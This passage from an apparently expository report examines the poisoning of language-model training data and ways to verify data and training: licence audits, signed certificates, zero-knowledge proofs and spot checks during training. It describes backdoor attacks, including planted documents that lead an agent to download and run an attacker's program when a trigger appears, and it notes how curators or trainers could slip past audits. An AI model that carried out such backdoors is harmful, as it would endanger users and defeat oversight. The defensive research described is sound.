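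People can screen small samples for defects. The three annotators of the Poison Fountain material read 322 documents and agreed almost perfectly about which had defects, with a score of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same instructions to six language models, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Cost is a smaller obstacle than reliability. At an assumed ten cents per million tokens, a model could read an 11-trillion-token corpus for $1.1 million, which a large laboratory could afford.

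Checks are more promising in narrow fields that have an accepted reference. A program could compare the dose on the mite page with the product's official label, or run a piece of code against tests for the task it claims to perform. Most of what people write has no such reference, including opinions about whether a Citroën is better than a Renault.

Some developers have a model paraphrase web pages before training, which removes strange strings and repeated commands. This doesn't solve the problem either, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the page's claims. When Graf and colleagues tested it, about two thirds of the planted claims about the world survived.

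Plain prose can also carry more dangerous instructions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that operate a computer through typed commands. Planted documents, which made up 0.1% of the training text, taught the models to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever a certain kind of ordinary file path appeared. When the documents stated this as a fact in normal technical writing, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 3.2% when the documents imitated conversations, which are easier to filter.

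Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to find nearly all such documents and would have few signs to detect them by, though they didn't test any filters. But every document planted in their attack has to link the trigger to the same command and web address, so a developer could list addresses that suddenly appear in many download commands. Someone would have to check the list, because legitimate installation guides repeat commands too. Treating repetition as suspicious also conflicts with the consensus rule, under which repetition across many sites is a reason to trust the command.

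Other proposals use the history of a page instead of its wording. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. These methods could flag a fluent falsehood without recognising it as false, but they would flag honest visitors' comments just as readily. Nobody has yet reported a detection rate for them.

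## Certificates and proofs of how data was processed

Even with hashes, signatures and filters, a developer must still trust the curator about much of how the data was processed. The hashes that Project Timestamper dated don't match extracted text, nobody can recount the copies of a claim once a curator has deleted the duplicates, and only the curator knows which filters ran. One response is to require the people who handle the data to sign a statement of what they did to it.

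Only the curator is in a position to do the checking, because it holds the raw pages, chose the filters and can see what they removed. No user can read two billion pages, and a thousand developers who all screen the same corpus with software mostly repeat each other's work. One careful check by the curator serves everyone who uses the data. A signed statement also identifies whom a wronged user can hold responsible if, for example, the curator claims to have removed every page below a certain quality score and didn't. Curators who offer data "as is" don't face that risk, so they have less reason to be careful.

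NSA and its partners ask for signed assurances at several stages. They suggest that users ask dataset suppliers and model developers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material. They say publishers of curated lists should certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material on the day of publication. Ideally, curators and model developers would also attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work.

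### What a certifier could truthfully sign

These requests differ a lot in how far anyone could check the answer.

| Statement | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| "We ran this program, with these settings, on this snapshot and got this corpus" | Run the program again and compare hashes |
| "Nothing in the corpus matches this list of known bad pages, dated 1 October" | Search the corpus for everything on the list |
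| "Our filter removed this share of the planted pages in this public test" | Repeat the test |
| "The corpus contains no known compromised data" | Impossible without knowing who is supposed to have known, and when |
| "The corpus contains nothing malicious or inaccurate" | No check could establish it |

A curator of web pages who signed the last statement would almost certainly be wrong, since two billion pages are bound to contain mistakes. Adding "to the best of our ability" makes the statement safe to sign, but it then describes the curator's effort instead of the data. The agencies' phrase "known compromised data" could be useful if the certificate named a dated list of such data, though the agencies don't point to one.

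The test result comes closest to the evidence the agencies want. The maintainers of StarCoder2's pipeline, for instance, could truthfully certify that it let through nearly all the Poison Fountain code in the test by Zhang and colleagues. A buyer would learn more from that than from a promise of clean data, but a curator has little reason to volunteer it. A good result would also cover only the attacks in the test, and attackers can read the result too.

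### Records behind a certificate

A certificate of how data was processed needs a record of the processing. The best-known format for such a record is the datasheet, a written account of why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and processed it, what it is for and who maintains it. People have to read datasheets one at a time, and Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that this becomes impractical when a model trains on hundreds of datasets, even if each has a good datasheet, which is rare.

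A Data Provenance Card is a structured file that lists each dataset's sources, creators, licence and languages, like a bibliography. Software can generate and search the cards, and a curator who merges two datasets can simply join their cards.

A software bill of materials, the kind of inventory that the G7 group outlined for AI systems, usually follows the SPDX or CycloneDX format. Both formats now have extensions for AI models, and SPDX's also covers datasets. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) observe in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that such formats specify what to record but depend on someone having reliable information to enter.

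Signing protects the record and the data from later tampering. The NSA advises whoever takes in a dataset to verify it as far as possible and sign it on arrival. The dataset should then go into an append-only signed database, which stores every lasting change, even a cropped image, as a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they stop the run and audit the database. This would catch an employee who quietly changed the dose on the beekeeping club's mite page from 5 ml to 50 ml after the page had arrived, but not a curator who filled in the datasheet carelessly and then signed it.

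### What audits of existing records found

Nobody has measured how accurately curators describe their filters, but several audits have checked a simpler fact, the licence.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues are part of the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace where AI datasets come from. In 2023 they audited 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune models. For each one, they gathered the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and elsewhere, then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the results by whether the licence allowed commercial use. The last column below gives a stricter count, calculated from the audit's table, that covers only the 432 datasets the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only.

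| Site | No licence listed | Listing too permissive, by the audit's count | Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 432 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 432 |

The auditors also found no licence for 30% of the datasets, so the sites were missing licences that could be found for about another 40%. The 29% and 27% include many omissions, because Longpre, Mahari and colleagues counted a listing as too permissive if the site gave no licence for a restricted dataset. Wrong labels are more serious. Hugging Face had labels for 215 of the restricted datasets, and 122 of those labels wrongly allowed commercial use. Contributors usually seem to have made an innocent mistake, applying the code's licence to the data. The audit also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which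 is open to dispute and affects about an eighth of the licences it recorded.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is a later, larger audit of 3,916 datasets from 659 organisations. It traced each dataset to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories, websites and papers, and compared the dataset's licence with the sources' terms. The two conflicted for 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours. Typically the dataset had a permissive licence or none, but its source material had a non-commercial restriction. For text, the restriction often came from an AI company whose model had generated the material and whose terms forbid using it to build competitors.

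Both audits covered text for the later stages of training, so neither measures raw crawls. But they show how information disappears when people repackage data, as each curator copies the dataset without some of its history.

Two audits from 2026 traced the losses further downstream and showed no obvious improvement. In February, Jewitt and colleagues examined datasets labelled with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences require anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the datasets lacked it, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the GitHub applications that used such data and models, 74.2% had both for their own code, probably because software developers have had decades to develop tools and habits for handling the same licences.

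In July, the same team published *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traces 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. "Share-alike" conditions, which require anyone who adapts a work to keep the same terms, reached the application in 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0 and appears in 1,656 applications, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence. The audit could include only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models whose publishers declare their training data.

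The top tenth of unlicensed datasets, which include ImageNet-1K and The Pile, accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked. Correcting a few dozen dataset records would therefore prevent many of these cases.

Handwritten records of processing are probably worse than handwritten records of licences, because the settings of forty filters are harder to write down than a licence. Certificates written by software are more promising, since a program can record its own hash, input and output automatically, whereas a person has to work out a licence.

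### Running the filter again

If the snapshot and the filter program are both public, an outsider can test a curator's certificate by repeating the work. They don't have to repeat all of it. Suppose the curator publishes a hash of the filtered output for each of the August 2026 crawl's 100,000 archive files, and an auditor then picks 300 files at random, filters them and compares the hashes. If the curator secretly skipped the filter on 1% of the files, the chance of catching it is

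1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

for 0.3% of the computing. The order matters, because a curator who knew the auditor's choice in advance could filter those 300 files properly and ignore the rest. Sampling is poor at finding small frauds. If the curator altered a single file, the auditor would have a 0.3% chance of picking it.

Some steps don't fit this scheme. Removing duplicates involves comparing pages across the entire crawl, so nobody can check it one file at a time. Classifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs) can give slightly different scores on each run, which may move a borderline page across the threshold. The curator would have to keep the order of the arithmetic fixed or store the scores. The scheme fails altogether if the corpus or the filter is secret, as it usually is at commercial laboratories.

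### Chips that report what they ran

Trusted hardware could help with secret data. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program in that area and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. To certify a filter run, the protected program would:

1. hash the snapshot as it reads it;
2. run the filter;
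3. hash the corpus that it writes out;
4. have the chip sign both hashes along with the program's own.

A user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, much as they would for a photograph from a signing camera. They don't need the data or the computing power to run the filter.

The program itself has to hash the data, because otherwise the chip's signature would cover only the program. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) warns that trusted hardware alone can't settle a dispute over which data a developer used. The paper relies on mathematical proofs for the training and uses trusted hardware as an optional addition to control access to data and settings.

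Users would also have to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign a report of a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that a handful of companies own the designs, which is a problem if rival governments are supposed to rely on the result. They estimate that chips designed to verify training would take six to ten years to develop and install. The overhead of using existing chips depends on the chip model and on how much data must enter the protected area, which for a full crawl is hundreds of terabytes.

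### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The prover first commits to the data, for instance by publishing its Merkle root. They then translate the computation into a very large set of equations and produce a short proof that they know values which satisfy all the equations and match the commitment. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second. The security is mathematical, so the user doesn't have to trust a chip maker or the prover.

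Producing the proof is the hard part. Among the earlier systems surveyed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the largest models have 13 billion parameters. zkLLM can prove one pass through a finished model of that size in under 15 minutes. VeriLoRA can prove one step of fine-tuning in about 250 seconds, but only for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take almost eight years, and the largest training runs have millions. The paper cites an estimate that proving a whole run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

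Akgül and colleagues report faster times for LoRA fine-tuning, between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds per step. Their system combines the proofs for all steps into one file of about 4 to 6 MB, which a user can check in under 200 milliseconds. It also ties the proof to a manifest of data sources, preprocessing steps and licences, and can enforce quotas, such as a maximum share of text from one source. However, the system doesn't check whether the manifest's labels are accurate. If someone has labelled a non-commercial dataset "MIT", the system won't count it towards the quota for non-commercial text, so the proof can pass even if the model exceeded that quota.

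These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the real one. The equations need whole numbers, while GPUs work with rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model first. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, the conversion raised perplexity by 2–3%, a small loss of quality. The difference matters more when a company has already trained a model in the normal way and wants to prove that training run.

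Filtering should be easier to prove than training, because a quality classifier is a small model that judges each page separately. Assuming a proof takes one second per page, 1,000 machines could prove the filtering of the October crawl in 25 days. The systems in the survey prove the use or training of models, so this estimate is untested.

### A plan for the largest models

Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues think the cost of proving everything is avoidable. In their design, a developer would prove only the steps that an auditor picks at random. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash,

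h = H(H(A) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(w₀)),

where A is a description of the model and training procedure, R(D) is the Merkle root of the dataset and R(w₀) is the root of the starting parameters. Including w₀ stops the developer from starting with a model that has already learned from undeclared data. During training, the GPUs hash some of their intermediate results at every step. If the auditor later picks step 40,000, the developer reruns it from saved parameters and proves that the results match both the published hashes and the committed data.

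A dishonest developer could still invent hashes for a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor would install a device on the network cables that hashes the traffic between machines. The designers acknowledge that it can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

They estimate that all this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from making GPUs give exactly the same result every time. There is some evidence for that part of the estimate, an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The rest is still a plan, and they list thirteen unsolved problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. They also don't yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token and include several of the largest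 current models.

### Spot checks during training

A system that already works at a smaller scale is the one that Liu and Sharma (2026) describe in *Training Witnesses*, published in September. It also checks a random sample of steps, but it does so while the training is running and without a full zero-knowledge proof. A second program runs beside the training program and treats each update of the model as follows:

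1. It records fingerprints of the model's parameters, of the training method's internal state and of the batch of text.
2. The training program makes the update, and the second program records fingerprints of the result.
3. The second program hashes these records to get a random number. In 1% of cases, the number triggers a check, in which the program goes back to the earlier state, repeats the declared update and compares the results.
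4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one with a hash.

The trainer can't tell which updates the verifier will check, because the random number that selects them depends on records that are already fixed. The trainer also can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss a bad update, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

Hashing billions of parameters at every update would be slow, so the system multiplies each matrix of parameters θ by a fixed, much narrower matrix Q and hashes the product θQ. If a trainer tampers with only a few parameters between updates, θQ changes. When Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a model against its own fingerprint, they could not change its behaviour much without the system detecting it.

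The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters. The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%, measured over 100 million tokens on two GPUs. It detected almost every attempt to add, remove or swap training data in the amounts earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

In those tests, however, the altered data was spread evenly over the run. If a trainer makes k false updates, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 95% for 300 false updates but only 1% for a single one. The 250 documents that can plant a hidden trigger might all fit into one large batch. The spot checks would probably miss that batch, although the attack could still fail because a model may well forget something it saw in only one update. Checking more updates would help but take more computation.

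A bigger worry is that the second program runs on a machine the trainer controls, and the fast version of the system protects its signing key only by scrambling the program's code. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify this program. That may be reasonable for a university group that wants other researchers to believe its results, but it is a lot to assume of a company with hundreds of engineers and a commercial reason to cheat. They also describe a version that replaces the scrambled code with cryptographic proofs, but their speed figures are for the fast version.

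| Method | Computation it covers | Largest model tested | Added cost | What a user must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a finished model | 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes per pass | The converted model stands in fairly for the real one |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step | The converted model stands in fairly for the real one |
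| *Training Witnesses* | Training from scratch | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory | The trainer can't forge the signing program |
| Design by Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues | Training from scratch | None yet | 2–10%, estimated, without the proofs | The auditor's device sees enough of the traffic |

### One chain from snapshot to model

Put together, these tools could connect a finished model to the crawl it came from. The chain needs five hashes:

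- s, the Merkle root of the snapshot;
- f, the hash of the filter program with its settings, blocklists and classifiers;
- c, the Merkle root of the filtered corpus;
- t, the hash of the training program;
- m, the hash of the finished model.

The curator signs (s, f, c) to state that it ran f on s and got c. The developer publishes a training record that connects c and t to m. An organisation that wants to use the model first hashes its own copy and compares the result with m. It then checks the training record, which should expose any undisclosed second dataset. Next, it compares c with the curator's certificate and either has somebody rerun the filter on a sample of files or checks a chip's signature. Finally, it looks up s in a public log to confirm that the curator started with the same snapshot as everyone else.

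Because f covers the software that extracts text from pages, the chain also links the captured page, which Project Timestamper has dated, to the text a model reads. One link still needs work, because *Training Witnesses* records fingerprints of short runs of tokens rather than a root such as c. A verifier therefore has to convert the corpus into tokens in the same way and look for matches. Liu and Sharma have built a public website that does something similar. It compares the fingerprints from a training run with a collection of known corpora and shows how much of the text matches.

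Suppose somebody changed the dose on the club's mite page to 50 ml, ten times the correct amount, the day before Common Crawl fetched the page. The snapshot includes the altered page, so s covers it. The page also passes the filter, which checks length, language and style, so c covers it too. The developer trains on exactly the corpus they declared, and the model learns the wrong dose even though every hash matches and everyone who signed told the truth. The chain proves that the developer used the declared data, but it contains no evidence about whether the snapshot was clean, because nobody checked the dose.

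If a filter's quality classifier was trained on poisoned examples, a proof of processing guarantees only that the curator used that classifier and no other.

The chain becomes much more useful once someone has noticed the mistake. A proof of about 1 KB shows that the altered page is in the snapshot, another shows that it passed the filter, and the training records identify every model trained on it. Without them, each user would have to ask each developer and hope for an honest answer. Searching the training records finds only exact matches, so it would miss a copy that the developer had paraphrased before training.

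It is less clear who should be responsible for the 50 ml dose. The curator promised to run a filter and did. To sign a statement that the dose is correct, the curator would need to know who wrote the page and whether that person was reliable, and curators who start from a web crawl almost never know this.

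## Corpora built only from known sources

A curator can avoid most of the uncertainty about who wrote a page by using only sources whose publisher, licence and history they know, instead of the open crawl. Such sources include court records, government reports, scientific archives and software repositories.

When a corpus comes from thirty known publishers, a small team can investigate all of them, which nobody could do for the owners of 2.16 billion pages. The team doesn't have to work out whether twenty websites belong to one person, or whether a stranger bought a domain just before the crawler arrived. Many of these publishers also keep a master copy. If a court decision in the corpus looks odd, anyone can compare it with the court's own version, whereas nobody keeps an official version of a beekeeping club's page. Adding a document to a court's records is also much harder for an outsider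 than buying a lapsed domain for $10. Finally, a known licence answers much of the question of permission, which hashes, signatures and filters don't address.

### Following one file of code to its origin

Code is the best example, because programmers already keep detailed histories of their work. Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive started in 2015, copies public source code together with its history. In 2019 it held almost 6 billion files from over 85 million places, according to *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019).

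The archive gives every file, folder and saved state of a project an identifier calculated from its content. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) explains that a file's identifier starts with "swh:1:cnt:", which gives the scheme, its version and the type of object, and ends with a hash. The scheme is now an international standard, which *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) lists as ISO/IEC 18670:2025.

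Suppose a volunteer at the beekeeping club publishes a small program that calculates the mite dose for a given number of hives. The archive hashes it in layers, much like a Merkle tree:

f = H(program file)
d = H(names and hashes of everything in the folder, including f)
c = H(d, earlier commits, author, date, message)
s = H(the repository's branches, including the one that points to c)

A commit is a saved version of a project, and a branch is a named line of commits. If someone changes 5 ml to 50 ml in the program, f changes, and so do d, c and s.

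The Stack v2, a dataset of code in 619 programming languages, takes most of its content from this archive. Its records include the identifiers, the repository's name, the commit date and the licence. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues describe how they built it in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). Like the curators of an index dataset, they published a list of where to find each item, but each entry is a hash instead of a web address. Nobody can later change the content a hash refers to, so split-view poisoning doesn't work.

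To trace the club's program, a user would:

1. fetch the file from Software Heritage, hash it and compare the result with f;
2. fetch the folder's listing, check that it includes f and hashes to d, and repeat this for any folders above it;
3. fetch the commit, check that it names the top folder and hashes to c, and read the author, date and message;
4. look up where the archive found the commit, and search for the same commit there if the repository is still online.

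The last step is easy because the identifiers use the same hashes as Git, the program most developers use to track versions. *How to use Software Heritage for archiving and referencing your source code* (2019) notes that anyone can generate and verify them independently. But the user needs the original file, and the text the model read may no longer match f because Lozhkov and colleagues removed personal information before training.

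### What the identifiers leave unchecked

The hashes link the file to a commit, but not the commit to a web address. Software Heritage records the address and the date of its visit separately, and if the repository has since disappeared, the user has to trust the archive for both. Whoever makes a commit can enter any author name and date. Because Git's hashes are SHA-1, authors could also prepare two versions of their own file with the same identifier, as they could with Common Crawl's index.

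The licence is the weakest part of the record. Lozhkov and colleagues found no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of repositories. For these, they ran a detection program on files that looked like licences or introductions, and applied the result to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. If the volunteer had copied code from a project with a stricter licence, the copy could easily get the wrong label. The dataset also includes files for which they found no licence at all, although in most countries that means the author has given no permission. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) states that there is no single licence for the content and that users must comply with the original ones.

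The identifiers can't show whether the code is safe either. Lozhkov and colleagues removed malicious code, and 15 volunteers looked through about 1,000 file types for low-quality material, but nobody could read every file. Their StarCoder2 pipeline let through nearly all the Poison Fountain code.

When the training files are known, a model's output can be compared with them to find possible sources. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a search tool that finds the 100 stored snippets most similar to a piece of code and then compares them with it in detail. On fragments of at least 60 tokens, it did up to 5.4% better than a standard plagiarism detector. They searched at most 100,000 snippets and tested the tool with altered fragments of stored code instead of real model output. A match shows that two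 pieces of code are alike, but doesn't show that the model learned one from the other.

### Open collections of text

Text has no equivalent of Software Heritage, so curators have to establish the history of each source themselves.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and books published before 1929. They worried most about "license laundering", in which someone republishes a work under a licence they had no right to give. They therefore accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. For YouTube, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels instead of accepting every video with an open licence.

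Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is about the same size as Kandpal and colleagues' corpus, at 7.4 TB of text against 7.6 TB, and covers many more languages, but its curators were less strict about licences. They included transcripts of about 2 million YouTube videos based on the uploader's licence, and relied on OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, for most of their scientific licences. Kandpal and colleagues excluded OpenAlex because it is known to give inaccurate licences. They also say that Common Corpus doesn't keep full licence details for every document, whereas Langlais and colleagues say that each item has a licence attached. Neither team measured how many of its licences are wrong.

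Common Pile doesn't fully meet its own standard. For code, it relies on the automatic licence detection in The Stack v2. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that some laundered material may remain, that some government publications quote books still in copyright, and that licences may have changed since they collected the data in late 2024.

Common Pile also includes some pages from the open crawl. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons licence, a standard open licence. The licence may cover only one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where it covered everything. Their check establishes what a website's licence covers, but not who controlled the domain when Common Crawl copied it, as early as 2013 for some pages. Careful users therefore still need to run the checks on this part of the corpus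 that relying on known sources was supposed to make unnecessary.

A newer corpus from the Dutch project GPT-NL applies stricter rules to the same kind of page. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, point out that a licence notice at the foot of a page may cover only the site's icons. They keep a page only if its whole domain has suitable licences and the notice is in the header or footer. They leave out Wikipedia because its share-alike terms might extend to any model trained on it.

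*The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes a similar collection for German. The token counts below are approximate because each team counts tokens differently. The Common Pile figure comes from Langlais and colleagues and may be too low, since Common Pile takes up slightly more space than their own corpus.

| Corpus | Tokens | Main languages | Basis for the licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | English, French, German and many others | Library and catalogue records, uploaders' labels |
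| Common Pile | 1 trillion | English | Curators' check of each source, automatic detection for code |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 523 billion | English, Dutch, German, Danish; much of it is code | Consent, or a short list of accepted licences |
| German Commons | 155 billion | German | Established providers with verifiable licences |

Smaller collections can keep better records. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a 3.1-billion-word corpus of pre-1918 Polish, lists every document's identifier and the basis of its rights. Even so, the holding libraries had declared only 93.0% of its Internet Archive documents to be in the public domain, and the curators flag the rest.

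### How the models compare

Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, so that any difference would come mainly from the data. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed corpora, including Common Corpus, on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, was best on most tests. The Common Pile model did better than the FineWeb model on MMLU and ARC, which use exam-style questions, but much worse on tests of everyday common sense. One of these, HellaSwag, depends heavily on content such as hobbies, sports and personal blogs, which Common Pile mostly lacks.

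They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat web-trained models of the same size and training length on over half the tests, and was especially good at code. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2. But the web-trained models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a later web-trained model of about the same size, did better on most tests after training on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the second Comma model. Because of that difference, the comparison is little help in judging the quality of the data, though it does show what a developer with access to more text can achieve.

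Common Corpus has weaker evidence behind it. The results only partly support the claim by Langlais and colleagues that their 1.2-billion-parameter model performs comparably to others of its size. The model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a grammar test, at 79.7% to 79.9%. On the other two tests, which ask the model to choose between two options, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored about 59% and guessing would score 50%.

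The best result comes from a corpus with looser rules. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Their 211-billion-token corpus clearly beat the Common Pile and Common Corpus, and came close to the best web datasets. However, it includes web pages selected by domain or by licence keywords, a lot of text written by AI models, and practice questions from a well-known mathematics test. The result suggests that exam-like material can make up for missing web text on benchmarks, but it is poor evidence that known sources alone are enough.

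### What developers give up

The most obvious objection to these corpora is that they contain too little text. By the Chinchilla results that Carlini and colleagues cite, the 2 trillion tokens in Common Corpus would suit a fairly large model, with about 90 billion parameters. But developers now train even small models on far more text than those results call for, and Langlais and colleagues consider their corpus large enough only for models of limited size. Developers can repeat the data, as Kandpal and colleagues did with some sources up to 16 times, but each repetition probably teaches the model less. Adding new text is a better answer, because curators have not yet collected most of the open material. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains overlapped with Common Corpus, so libraries and archives hold a great deal that web crawls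 miss.

Much of that material is old. A public-domain beekeeping manual from before 1929 won't explain how to treat varroa, the mite that most beekeepers now worry about, because varroa spread to western honeybees decades later. Common Pile includes 20 openly licensed news outlets, which helps a little. Van Oort and colleagues don't expect GPT-NL's training data to cover everything, so they want the model to interpret documents from a trusted database. This suits an organisation that has such a database, but it doesn't help a chatbot that searches the open web.

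Coverage of languages is uneven for the same reason. Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens in only nine languages. Its 8 billion Dutch tokens are mostly about 140 years old, according to van Oort and colleagues. Their project added 36 billion Dutch tokens, so a national effort can make a difference where archives and public bodies cooperate. Copyright still limits what such projects can publish. In the *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025), 58.1% of the entries have only a description and a link, because the curators had no right to redistribute the text. Languages with few digitised archives would gain least from this approach, and the open web may hold most of their available text.

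Careful selection is also slow. EleutherAI's announcement of its corpus, *The Common Pile v0.1*, says the work took two years and involved twelve partner organisations. But once a group publishes its corpus, anyone can use it. Checking a publisher also remains useful for documents it releases later, as long as its licence and procedures stay the same.

Newer text would cost far more. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a model's training data, even at low wages, would take billions of dollars. Large companies can afford to license newspapers and books, but universities usually can't. GPT-NL itself trained its model partly on privately licensed text that it doesn't share. Supporters of known sources can answer that the open crawl also favours rich developers, since the agencies' advice leaves it to those who can afford to check it. Free corpora also give everyone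 a reasonable starting point. But companies with money can fill the gap in recent and everyday text, so a strict rule would probably strengthen the largest ones, and this seems the hardest objection to answer.

### Tampering with known sources

A known publisher doesn't necessarily control every word it publishes. Common Pile uses Wikipedia's official snapshots, which are open to frontrunning. It also includes answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and comments on GitHub projects, both of which strangers can write. Requiring an open licence doesn't stop an attacker, who can attach one to a poisoned program. The 250 documents that can plant a hidden trigger would be a small addition to a code collection with hundreds of millions of files.

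Repetition may make this worse. Kandpal and colleagues assumed their smaller sources were high quality and repeated them about six times over 1 trillion tokens. A planted document in one of those sources would also be repeated about six times.

A known publisher can itself be a risk. Common Pile's news sources include Tasnim, an Iranian agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, because it publishes under an open licence. Developers who don't want state propaganda have to screen for it separately from the licence check. Because the sources are named, they can at least remove all of a publisher's articles at once.

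## How much of a dataset must be verified

Few developers will train only on known sources, and nobody can check every page of the open web. They could check part of a corpus, such as the pages of large publishers or everything about medicine. How much this helps depends mainly on how much poisoned data an attack needs. If an attacker has to control a fixed share of the data, checking most of it makes the attack much harder. But if a few hundred documents are enough in a corpus of any size, the attacker can fit them into even a small unchecked part.

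### From a percentage to a number

Until 2025, researchers usually described the attacker's task as a percentage of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues calculated the price of controlling 0.01% of an image dataset, a share they chose because earlier attacks had worked at about that level. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported attacks that poisoned 0.1% of a language model's training data, the simplest of which still worked at 0.001%.

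In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 110 million tokens, or about 65,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, larger models would be safer because they train on more data, so the attacker would have to write more.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla results recommend, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times.

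Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the model's input. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

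They had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
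|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the poisoned share of the data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found much the same with other behaviours. They taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using n examples of which β were poisoned, this formula fitted the success rate:

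success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

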